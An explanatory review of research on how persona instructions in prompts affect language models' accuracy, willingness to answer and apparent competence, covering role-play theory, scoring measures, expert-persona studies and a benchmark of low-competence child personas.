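# How persona instructions change a language model's accuracy, confidence and willingness to judge

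## What is a persona instruction, and what could it change?

A persona instruction is text that a developer or user puts into a prompt to give a large language model an identity, a profession, a temperament or a level of knowledge. Examples are "You are an expert in physics" and "act as a blunt analyst". A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and the prompt is the text it starts from. Persona instructions spread soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that recommended opening a prompt with "Act as a" and a role. Researchers have since tried to measure whether persona instructions make models better at tasks, often with conflicting results.

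A persona is slightly different from a request for a certain style. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, lists the two as separate parts of a prompt. Asking for a "clear and curt paragraph about llamas" is a style instruction, while asking the model to pretend to be a shepherd and write a limerick about llamas assigns a role. The distinction is less clear when the instruction describes a temperament. "Be blunt" is a style instruction and "you are a blunt analyst" is a persona, and an experimenter who adds both at once cannot tell which one changed the model's answers.

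### How the instruction reaches the model

An application sends a chat model a list of messages, each labeled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, distinguishes messages from OpenAI, from the developer who builds the application, and from the user, and ranks their authority in that order. Most research papers use "system prompt" for the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. OpenAI now reserves "system" for its own messages and calls the developer's instructions a "developer message", but their function is the same.

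A persona can go in the system or developer message, or in the user message. In its guide for programmers, OpenAI puts "Talk like a pirate" in the developer message and a question about JavaScript semicolons in the user message. The guide compares the developer message to a function and the user message to its arguments. Someone typing into a chat window usually has no access to the system prompt, so they write the persona at the start of the question. The *Model Spec* treats the two messages interchangeably where they do not conflict. However, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), which covers six models, reports that the effect of an expert persona depends on its placement as well as on the model and the task, so a result from one position may not carry over to the other.

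### Why a model can play a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain the behaviour as role-play. They start from the base model, which is the network after only its first stage of training. In that stage it learns to estimate P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token (a word or part of a word) given all the tokens so far. The training text includes novels, interviews, biographies and newspaper articles, by and about every sort of person, so a network that predicts it well has learned how different people talk. When a dialogue begins with a short description of a speaker, the most plausible continuation is what someone who fits the description would say. The description changes the context, and therefore the probabilities, but not the network itself.

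Shanahan and colleagues add that the model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation, rather than settling on one in advance, and each new line narrows the range. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the answerer never picks an object and only keeps each reply consistent with the earlier ones. The instruction "You are an expert in physics" specifies a field, and the model fills in manner, caution and length from whatever the training text associates with experts. A persona that names only a skill may therefore also change the model's tone, and perhaps make it more confident than the user intended.

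Role-play also cannot give a model information it lacks. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and it names France as the reigning champions. On the role-play account, it is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. Telling the model to play an expert, however knowledgeable, would not give it the 2022 result.

The 2023 paper is about base models, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well the metaphor applies after further training. Commercial chatbots have had further training, on conversations in which the network plays the assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the account to these systems. They propose that the first stage of training teaches the network many personas, and the later stage refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They are unsure how complete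 this account is.

Some support comes from measurements of the networks' internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 275 roles, with five system prompts for each role and 240 questions, and recorded each network's average internal activity as it answered. The roles differed most along a dimension running from figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. In the one model family whose base version they could examine, the dimensions were nearly identical before and after the later training, which suggests that the network already had most of this repertoire before that training.

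If that picture is right, "you are an expert analyst" calls for a much smaller change than "you are a fool", since the default assistant already resembles an analyst. This is an inference from the geometry, and it doesn't yet tell us how either instruction affects accuracy. Lu and colleagues also observed that models given a role close to the default, such as lawyer, typically took it on while still describing themselves as an AI. The no-persona baseline, which is the same model on the same task without the persona instruction, therefore still has a character, that of the Assistant. Studies still need that baseline, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that some of the 21 papers they reviewed, all of which used personas to improve performance, didn't include one.

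### Kinds of persona

Five kinds recur in the experiments.

| Kind | What it assigns | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Skill in a field, usually that of the question | "You are an expert in abstract algebra." |
| Low-competence | Limited knowledge | "You are a person with primary school level education." |
| Temperament | A manner, without a skill | "You are blunt and say exactly what you think." |
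| Demographic | Membership of a social group | "You are a Hispanic woman." |
| Safety | Responsibility for preventing harm | "You are a Safety Monitor. Check each request for possible harm." |

The expert and low-competence wordings follow Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who vary the expert's specialty from broad ("math") to narrow ("groups and rings") and the level of schooling from none to graduate. The temperament prompt and the wording of the safety prompt are illustrations. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* is the source of the title "Safety Monitor", which it treats as an expert persona. The kinds overlap in other ways too. For example, a "blunt analyst" has both a temperament and a profession.

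Low-competence personas differ from others because a lower score can mean that the model is simulating the persona successfully. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* treats a persona as an agent that the prompt sets up and the model simulates, and an agent with little knowledge should get things wrong.

Demographic personas are mostly used to stand in for human respondents in surveys or to predict how people vote. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways of writing them. Some address the model directly ("You are a..."), others set up an interview, and the demographic group can be stated openly or only implied by a name such as "Ms. Garcia". *Principled Personas* instead treats names such as Fatima and Gustavo as irrelevant details that should not affect performance. Both uses are defensible, because a name has no bearing on an arithmetic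 problem but does carry information about who is supposed to be speaking.

### What can change in an answer

A persona could change several things about an answer, and studies that report a single score tend to combine them. Factual question answering has the clearest terms for separating them. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, and sorts every response into correct, incorrect or not attempted. These categories give an attempt rate, which is the share of questions on which the model commits to an answer, and a conditional accuracy, which is the share of those attempts that are correct.

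If a model faces N questions, attempts A of them and gets C right, then C/N = (A/N) × (C/A). In words:

share correct = attempt rate × conditional accuracy

The share of wrong answers is the attempt rate times one minus the conditional accuracy. When a multiple-choice test requires an answer to every question, the attempt rate is 100 percent and overall accuracy equals conditional accuracy. A persona that only made the model more willing to answer could not raise the score on such a test, but it could on open questions, which the model can decline to answer.

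The other outcomes concern how the model answers, or why it does not. Wei and colleagues ask, for example, which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. "It was Weghorst, but I'm not certain" is a hedged answer, and it still counts as an attempt. "I don't know" is an abstention. A refusal is a reply that declines because the request breaks a rule or might cause harm. There would be no reason to refuse this question, but refusals are common with others. Stated confidence is the figure a model gives when someone asks how sure it is, and separate research tests whether such figures match the actual rate of correct answers.

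Distinguishing abstention, refusal and hedging takes some care in grading. SimpleQA's "not attempted" grade covers any reply that neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it, so it includes both abstentions and refusals. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses separate instructions for grading hedging and refusal. The hedging instructions cover opposing arguments, expressions of uncertainty and caveats, while the refusal instructions cover only whether the model complied with the request or declined, so a response can be graded as both compliant and heavily hedged.

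Factual tests differ in how they score hedged answers. SimpleQA marks an answer wrong if any part of it contradicts the reference, hedged or not. A later revision, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), counts a hedged list of candidates as not attempted if the model never commits to one. "Either Weghorst or van Dijk" would probably be an error under the first rule and a non-attempt under the second. If a persona made a model vaguer, the same replies could therefore appear as more errors in one study and fewer attempts in another.

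### One hundred questions

An invented example shows how much the attempt rate alone can change a score. A cautious model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 right and 12 wrong. After someone adds a blunt persona, the model attempts 95. It answers the original 60 as before, and gets 14 of the 35 extra questions right and 21 wrong.

| | Cautious | With blunt persona |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 60 | 95 |
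| Right | 48 | 62 |
| Wrong | 12 | 33 |
| Not attempted | 40 | 5 |
| Conditional accuracy | 80% | 65% |

The identity holds in both columns, since 0.60 × 0.80 gives 0.48 and 0.95 × 0.653 gives 0.62. Correct answers rise by 14 points, but the instruction adds no knowledge. The 14 extra right answers were already the model's best guesses, and it had held them back together with 21 wrong ones. Reporting only the 14-point rise could lead readers to conclude that bluntness makes models more accurate.

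Which column is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a right answer, nothing for a non-attempt and minus p for a wrong answer. The cautious model then scores 48 − 12p and the blunt one 62 − 33p, so they tie at p = 2/3. If a wrong answer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good, the blunt persona has made the results worse. The same paper also uses an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share correct and the accuracy on attempted questions, which ranks the blunt version higher, at 64 against 60.

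Real models differ in the same way. On SimpleQA in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35 percent of the questions unattempted and got 28.9 percent right, while GPT-4o attempted nearly all of them and got 38.2 percent right. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude got 44.5 percent right and GPT-4o got 38 percent. The two models also differ in knowledge, so a closer parallel is a single model tested under two settings. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on a little over 100 factual questions with its step-by-step reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, the model skipped fewer questions (7.7 percent against 14.7) and gave more right answers (71.8 against 68.6) and more wrong ones (20.5 against 16.7). These gaps are not much larger than the variation between runs, so they illustrate the pattern but are weak evidence about that model.

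Longer answers are harder to treat this way because a model doesn't commit to its answer at any single point in a paragraph. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of measures for questions about images: whether a response covers the essential facts, and whether it avoids contradicting any. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5 on coverage but worse on avoiding contradictions. A persona that makes a model more talkative could likewise improve its coverage while leading it to contradict more facts.

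### Two explanations

One hypothesis is that a persona brings out latent capability, which is ability the model has but does not show under an ordinary prompt. The rival hypothesis is that a persona changes only how readily the model commits to an answer, how confident it sounds, and what it emphasizes.

If a language model is role-playing a character, a persona instruction could change both how much of its ability it shows and the manner of its responses. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the model's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all the characters it can produce, so the default assistant may not show everything the model can do. Marks and colleagues stress that the model's actual capabilities limit how well it can play any character. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) concludes that personas mainly change the manner of responses.

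Anthropic's advice on roles has also changed. An earlier guide promised "enhanced accuracy" and a "virtual domain expert", while the current one, *Prompting best practices*, says only that a role focuses the model's behaviour and tone. The earlier guide supported its promise with an example in which the model reviewed a software contract. Without a role, the model noted that damages were capped at $500 and called the clauses typical. As general counsel of a large company, it called the same cap grossly inadequate and advised against signing. But the role was not the only difference, because the second prompt also said that the software was for core infrastructure and asked for a professional opinion. The two answers also disagree about who would own the customer's modifications, so one of them must be wrong on that point. The guide does not include the contract, so readers cannot tell whether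 the general counsel answer was more accurate or only more critical.

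## Do expert personas make answers more accurate?

Larger studies have found that an expert persona usually makes little difference to a language model's score on exam questions, and sometimes lowers it. Several groups ran earlier, smaller tests in 2023, and most reported gains. Exam questions have known answers, so accuracy is much easier to measure on them than in a contract review.

### The early gains

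Some of the largest gains appear in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested the June 2023 version of ChatGPT on twelve sets of reasoning problems. They first wrote a role suited to the task, such as an excellent math teacher talking to a student, sent it to the model several times, and chose the reply that sounded most in character. They then put the role and that reply before every question, so that the model was already in the role when it answered.

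The table gives the percentage of correct answers on seven of the twelve sets. The middle column is for a prompt that only adds "Let's think step by step" to the question.

| Task | No role | "Step by step" | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (multiple-choice math) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
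| MultiArith (simpler arithmetic) | 97.3 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Tracking a flipped coin | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |

The biggest improvements are in the last three rows, which are tasks that ChatGPT normally answered without writing out any steps. For example, when asked for the last letters of "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian", the model with no role wrote "saznln". As a teacher, it went through the names one at a time and correctly answered "sann". Kong and colleagues conclude that the role indirectly triggers chain-of-thought, meaning reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. The "step by step" prompt does this directly, and it beat the role on coins and objects. However, the role also helped on AQuA and SVAMP, where the model already wrote out its steps, so triggering chain-of-thought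 can't be the whole explanation.

It's also unclear whether expertise caused the improvement. On AQuA, which has 254 questions, the model got 60.2 percent as a mathematician and 59.8 percent as a police officer or a farmer, a difference of one question. On SVAMP the mathematician and the police officer tied. Only the math teacher did better than both, and the two roles described as incompetent (a careless student and a "math rookie") did worse than no role.

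The chosen reply was responsible for much of the improvement on the last-letter task. The role alone brought the score to 60.8 percent, friendly but generic replies raised it to between 69 and 76, and the chosen reply raised it to 84.2. Kong and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to immersion in the role. But the chosen reply also restated the task, and the generic ones didn't, so repetition is another possible cause. Most people who use a persona write only one sentence. The closest match in the paper, "From now on, you are a math teacher", scored 57.1 percent on AQuA, which is nine more correct answers than with no role. The 63.8 percent in the table is the score of the best of four versions that the researchers compared on the same 254 questions, so it is probably a little too high.

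In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write its own personas. For each request, they gave it three examples and had it write a paragraph describing the ideal person to respond. For "Describe the structure of an atom", it described a physicist who understands protons, neutrons, electron shells, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. GPT-3.5 then answered the request with that paragraph in its prompt. When GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones, it preferred the expert answer 48.5 percent of the time and the ordinary one 23 percent of the time.

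They say good prompts can "drastically" improve the quality of answers, but they didn't measure whether the answers were correct. In the atom example, the expert answer discusses the electromagnetic and nuclear forces and the ordinary answer does not. The persona paragraph already mentioned those forces, so it may have worked as an outline. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and a language model acting as judge may simply favor longer answers. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, by Hu, Rostami and Thomason, reports that when Mistral-7B graded its own answers one at a time, it gave the higher grade to those of a mathematician persona in 68 of 100 comparisons. But on a separate set of math questions, a stronger judge scored Mistral almost three points out of ten lower with that persona than without it.

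Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, measured accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects that several later studies also use. They asked Vicuna-13B, an open model, which answer it would choose "if you were" a high school computer science expert, for example. The model scored highest when impersonating an expert in the question's subject, lower as an expert in a related subject, and lower still as an expert in an unrelated field. This order held in all four of the benchmark's broad areas, but not in every subject. In high school macroeconomics, for instance, the model scored close to chance as the matching expert.

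Every prompt contained a persona, and the most neutral ones were "student", "average student", "person" and "average person". Without a no-persona baseline, a higher score with an expert persona than with "average person" could mean either that the expert persona raised the model's accuracy or that "average person" lowered it.

### What the early experiments left out

This gap was fairly common. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found 21 papers that used personas to improve performance, by filtering 170 papers that mentioned personas or role-play and following the citations of those they kept. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, often identified just as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-3.5". In one paper, a stronger model processed the persona's responses before the comparison, so any improvement could have come from that model.

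In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to repeat the expert result, along with several other prompting techniques, on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many benchmark questions contain errors, so they picked 750 sound ones by hand from five reasoning benchmarks and double-checked the grading. Expert personas raised accuracy by an average of 1 percent, which is not statistically significant (χ² = 1.57, p = .21). One sentence in the paper calls the improvement significant, but the p-value and the paper's conclusion show that the word "no" is missing.

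This tests a slightly different claim, since Xu and colleagues had measured GPT-4's preferences and not correctness. It also can't rule out a small benefit, because a rough calculation from the reported χ² gives a range from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about two and a half. Gains of ten points, like the one on AQuA, are well outside that range. Vaugrante and colleagues also found no average gain from "Let's think step by step", even though GPT-3.5 was one of their models. If a role helps mainly by getting a model to reason in writing, it would do little on questions where asking for the reasoning directly doesn't help either.

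### A test of 162 roles

Zheng, Pei and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023). The current version of the paper covers nine models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. The researchers collected 162 roles, of which 112 are occupations such as lawyer, physicist and baker, and most of the others are relationships such as mother, boss and stranger. They drew 2,410 questions from 26 MMLU subjects and sorted them into eight fields to tell whether a role matched a question.

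Each role appeared in four wordings. Two assigned the model the role ("You are a lawyer") and two described its audience ("You are talking to a lawyer"). The control prompt contained only the question. Testing 162 roles in four wordings on 2,410 questions required more than 1.5 million answers per model.

The researchers analyzed the answers with a mixed-effects regression, which in simplified form is:

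accuracy = β₀ + β(role) + u(model) + error

Here β₀ is the control's accuracy and β(role) is the change in accuracy associated with a role. The term u(model) accounts for each model's overall accuracy, so that a strong model doesn't make the roles look better than they are. None of the 162 roles had a β(role) reliably above zero. Most had no significant effect, and some lowered accuracy, such as "ecologist" on Mistral. More roles lowered accuracy on Llama-3-70B than on the smaller Llama, while no role had a significant effect on Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B.

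Roles in the same field as the question produced four more correct answers per thousand than other roles. The difference is statistically significant because the experiment is so large, but few users would notice it. It also only compares roles with each other, so it doesn't show that a lawyer persona beats no persona on legal questions. Prompts that gave the role to the audience did slightly better than prompts that gave it to the model. We would expect the opposite if the model had to take on an expert's identity to use an expert's knowledge.

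Zheng and colleagues' regression adjusts for differences between models but not for differences in difficulty between questions, so it could have missed a gain of a fraction of a point. More importantly, their prompts told the chat models to reply with only the option number, so a role could not lead the models to write out their reasoning, as it did where Kong and colleagues found their largest gains. The study is therefore good evidence that a short role doesn't improve answers given without written working, but much weaker evidence about problems that need several steps. Choosing the best role for each question after the fact would have raised accuracy considerably, but none of the methods Zheng and colleagues tried for predicting that role came close to the same gain.

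### What should an expert persona do?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues approached the problem by first asking what a persona ought to do. They argue that an expert persona should at least do no harm, that irrelevant details such as a name should have no effect, and that relevant details such as education should change performance in the expected direction. They turned each of these into a measure. Let M(p, T) be the share of correct answers on task T with persona p, and let ∅ stand for no persona. The first measure, Expertise Advantage, is the gap between an expert and the baseline:

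Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

If a model gets 70 percent of physics questions right without a persona and 72 percent right as a physics expert, the persona's advantage is 2 percentage points. This advantage should never be negative.

Robustness applies the same subtraction to a set I of irrelevant personas and keeps the worst result:

Rob(I, T) = the minimum of Adv(p, T) over all p in I

The researchers used twelve names and six favourite colours. If the score stays at 70 percent with eleven of the names and drops to 64 percent with the other, Robustness for names is −6 points, where the ideal value is zero.

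Fidelity compares two rankings of the same personas, the expected one and the one the scores produce. It uses Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. With no ties, this is:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) ÷ all pairs

Six levels of education make 15 pairs. If 12 pairs come out as expected and 3 are reversed, τ is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. A value of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

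The experiment tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on factual knowledge, mathematics and logic. Some personas were the same for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in biology". Gemma-2-27B generated the others for individual questions, with a broad, a focused and a niche expert for each, for example in physics, classical mechanics and elastic collisions.

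Expert personas had a positive or non-significant effect on 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. A persona that had no effect would score 100 percent on this measure, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that personas improved accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B had the best results, with no significant losses from any of the question-specific experts and improvements on 10 of 27 tasks (37 percent) with the focused ones. With niche experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22 percent of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

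The worst-case effect of names and colours was statistically significant in 14 to 59 percent of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. Some of this is probably chance, since Robustness is based on the worst of several scores. If names had no effect and the twelve tests were independent, at least one name would still show a significant drop on about a quarter of tasks (1 − 0.975¹² ≈ 0.26). Llama-3.1-8B showed an effect of names on 59 percent of tasks, far more than that. A regression also showed a significant average loss from these personas. In a few tasks, even the worst name or colour did better than no persona, so almost any opening sentence seems to have helped in those tasks.

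Results for Fidelity were weaker. In most tasks, experts in the right field, a related field and an unrelated field performed about equally well, and the level of specialization made no reliable difference in 74 to 88 percent of tasks. This measure is crude on any single task because three levels of specialization give only three pairs to compare. Across all tasks and models combined, each step up in specialization added 0.8 percentage points, and each step closer to the right field added 0.2. Expert personas tailored to each question, especially the focused and niche ones, beat the no-persona baseline by a significant margin, but personas that stayed the same for the whole task did not.

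The advantage of the niche experts may have little to do with expertise. To write "You are an expert in modular arithmetic", Gemma has to identify the technique the question calls for, and the persona then passes this on to the model that answers. A model with 3 billion parameters thus gets a hint from a model nine times its size. One of the examples that Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave Gemma is almost an instruction for how to do the task. The task is to answer from a passage that contradicts real-world facts, and the niche expert is skilled at using information from such passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". This is one of the two tasks that the researchers single out as improving, or at least not getting worse, in every model. A fair test would compare the persona with the same hint given without the identity, for example "This question is about modular arithmetic".

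### A reported loss of accuracy

Hu and colleagues tested six models. Five have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the sixth, Mixtral, is larger and combines several smaller networks. Eight of their twelve personas are experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and the humanities, and the other four describe a way of behaving, such as being a critic. Each persona came in three lengths, from a label of about five tokens ("You are a mathematician") to a paragraph of about 150 tokens, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in the style of *ExpertPrompting*.

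On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent without a persona to 68.0 percent with the shortest version and 66.3 percent with the longest. These figures seem to describe a single model, since Qwen2.5-7B scores 71.7 percent without a persona elsewhere in the paper and no other model comes close. The results for the three ordinary chat models that the paper lists separately vary a great deal:

| Model | No added persona | Matched persona | Average of all twelve personas |
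|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts it learned in the first stage of training. This fits their findings that longer personas did more harm than short ones, and that personas harmed Llama, which they consider the model most optimized to follow system prompts, far more than Mistral. But they offer this only as a possible explanation, and their more detailed results give reasons to doubt it.

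Llama's score on the social science questions fell 55.5 points, from 77.3 percent to 21.8 percent. Random guessing among four options would score about 25 percent, and a loss of recall has no obvious way to push a score below that. A score of 21.8 looks more like a model that keeps favouring one letter whatever the question is. None of the twelve personas matched the social sciences or MMLU's "Other" category, so the researchers used the "helpful assistant" persona for both. Llama's score on "Other" fell by only 6.2 points. It is hard to see why the same words would block nearly everything the model knows about one group of subjects and leave most of the other intact.

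The scoring method could produce this pattern. The model is shown five solved examples and then the question, and the researchers check which of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as the next token, without having it write an answer. They chose this method so that the score would reflect knowledge and not the ability to follow a format. But a persona can change how the model tends to begin its reply. If it is about to start with words such as "As an expert, I would", all four letters become unlikely, and their ranking may be a poor guide to the answer the model would eventually give.

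Llama also lost 4.4 points when the researchers removed its default system prompt and put nothing in its place. Part of the loss may therefore come from departing from the format used in Llama's training, whatever the new text says. Hu and colleagues compared personas with each other and with no persona, but not with irrelevant text of the same length. A 150-token paragraph about the weather would help separate the effect of a persona from that of a long preface.

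Written answers provide some independent evidence that a persona can reduce accuracy, probably in ways that don't depend on letter probabilities. When asked for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, Mistral-7B correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but with the math persona it began adding up outcomes incorrectly. The researchers also report lower average scores with personas for math, coding and the humanities on a benchmark of written answers, though it has only ten questions per subject and a language model grades the answers. The MMLU results are still weak evidence that personas harm answers by suppressing recall.

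### Why the results differ

| | Zheng and colleagues | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | A role in a few words | One sentence, sometimes specific to the question | A label or a paragraph, for a broad field |
| Questions | 2,410 from MMLU | 21,575 from five datasets | All 14,042 in MMLU |
| How the model answers | Writes an option number | Writes a response, from which a program extracts the answer | Writes nothing; researchers compare letter probabilities |
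| Usual effect of an expert | None, or a small loss | None, or a small gain if specific | A loss of 1 to 22 points |

The choice of models does not fully explain the difference in results, since Luz de Araujo et al. and Hu et al. both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama lost 22 points on MMLU in one study, while in the other no model had significant losses on more than 22 percent of tasks with any type of expert persona. The benchmarks also overlap in subject matter. Fourteen of the second study's 27 tasks come from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, including psychology and economics, which MMLU counts among the social sciences.

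Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert personas helped or did no harm on history questions in all nine models. This suggests that personas don't interfere with recall, since history questions should be among the first to suffer if they did. The subjects where expert personas hurt or failed to help were physics and engineering, and many of those questions require calculation.

All three groups tested Qwen2.5-7B, so their results on it can be compared more closely. Zheng and colleagues found that none of their 162 roles changed its accuracy significantly. Hu and colleagues report a loss of 3.6 points on what appears to be the same model, with a persona of about five tokens. Both groups used MMLU and very short personas, and Zheng's sample of 2,410 questions should have been large enough to show a loss of that size. The main remaining differences are the five solved examples and the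 use of letter probabilities instead of a written answer. The scoring method is therefore the most likely cause of the disagreement, but nobody has tested this by scoring the same prompts both ways.

The persona's length and wording probably also affect accuracy. Lengthening the persona from a label to a paragraph lowered accuracy by a further 1.7 points in Hu and colleagues' main result, while making the expert more specific improved accuracy in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment. These findings are compatible because even the niche personas were only one sentence long. Naming a topic such as "elastic collisions" tells the model something about the problem, while a long description of a mathematician's virtues gives no information about it.

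Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a program that extracts answers from written responses by looking for expected patterns of text. If a persona makes the model phrase its conclusion in an unusual way, the program may miss a correct answer and count it as wrong. This could account for part of the 30-point drop from an irrelevant name or colour, which is otherwise surprisingly large. Reading a sample of the responses marked wrong would show how many contain the right answer.

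### Larger and newer models

The strongest models in these accuracy tests are GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Vaugrante and colleagues tested in June 2024. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable, so the exact figures may not apply to them. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* is more recent (May 2026), but it uses open-ended questions and has a language model score the answers on six qualities, one of which is accuracy.

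Comparisons between model sizes don't show a clear trend either. Zheng and colleagues found that larger models were neither more nor less sensitive to roles overall. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models gained more from question-specific experts, but that irrelevant persona details, such as names and colours, harmed their performance just as easily. The researchers also tried telling the models to ignore such details, or having them answer first without a persona and then revise. These measures reduced the damage only in the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and made most of the smaller ones perform worse.

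I expect current models to show smaller gains than Kong and colleagues found, because many of them now reason at length before answering even when the prompt doesn't give them a role.

 That is a prediction from the proposed mechanism, and it needs a direct test.

Nearly all of this research also concerns personas that contain no expert knowledge. *mimeo* (2026), which describes a way to turn an expert's published work into instructions for AI agents, points out that most studies use short personas with just a name and a role label. A prompt that includes a physicist's writing on collisions gives the model information it can use, so it might improve accuracy even if "You are a physicist" does not.

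## Does a persona with little knowledge make the model less able?

If a persona determined how much ability a language model could use, a model playing an expert should do better on hard questions, and a model playing a small child should fail them. The child persona is easier to test because a model that normally solves calculus problems has room to get worse. An expert persona can raise a score only if the model has unused ability, and nobody knows in advance whether it does.

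However, a model can sound less able without scoring lower. In one of the dialogues in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, a model plays a one-year-old whose mother tells a story about a boy called Maxi. Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out. When asked where Maxi will look for it, the model replies "Cup-cup! Choco!" It talks like a baby but correctly names the cupboard, which most children can't work out until they are about four.

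### RoleCapBench

Luz de Araujo and colleagues included levels of schooling among their personas, but a more recent benchmark tests such personas on school exams. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoleCapBench, a set of 1,568 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions are split equally among four levels: elementary, intermediate, high school and A-level (the exams English pupils take at about 18). The first three levels use New York State exams.

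The six roles are kindergartener, primary school student, middle school student, high school student, college student and university teacher. Each should be able to answer questions only up to its level of education. A middle school student, for example, should manage the elementary and intermediate questions but not the rest. Every question is above the kindergartener's level, and none is above the college student's or the teacher's. The researchers could therefore measure accuracy separately on questions within a role's level and on questions above it.

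The experiment used three small open-weight models, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3.5-4B and OLMo-3-7B-Think, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Without a role, the models answered 89.0, 91.6 and 85.9 percent of all questions correctly. When given only a sentence such as "You are a kindergarten student", they averaged 88.4, 91.5 and 85.3 percent over the six roles, and they did about as well in the kindergarten student role as in the university teacher role. On the A-level questions, they scored 77, 86 and 73 percent as the kindergarten student.

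The researchers then tried seven more elaborate prompts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions above the role's level, where a faithful simulation should score low.

| Prompt | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 84.4 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| Role with a description of its abilities and style | 83.0 | 87.3 | 80.8 |
| Sample reasoning that ends in a random guess | 66.7 | 73.3 | 78.6 |
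| Ban on knowledge beyond the role | 51.9 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| Instruction to answer "idk" beyond the role's level | 37.2 | 43.4 | 80.2 |
| The same, with a syllabus for the role | 55.5 | 69.6 | 81.5 |
| Ban, with the start of the reasoning already written | 49.8 | 52.7 | 24.9 |
| The same, with a syllabus | 56.8 | 46.4 | 37.3 |

Describing the child in more detail made almost no difference. Telling the model what to do with a hard question made a large difference in Gemma and Qwen, and the simplest such instruction, to answer "idk", worked best. But Gemma also became too cautious, and its accuracy on questions within the role's level fell from 91.2 to 78.8 percent. Prompts alone had no effect on OLMo. Its answers changed only when the researchers wrote the opening of its reasoning, which said it would not try to understand questions beyond its role. Its accuracy within the role's level then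 also fell, from 88.1 to 51.1 percent.

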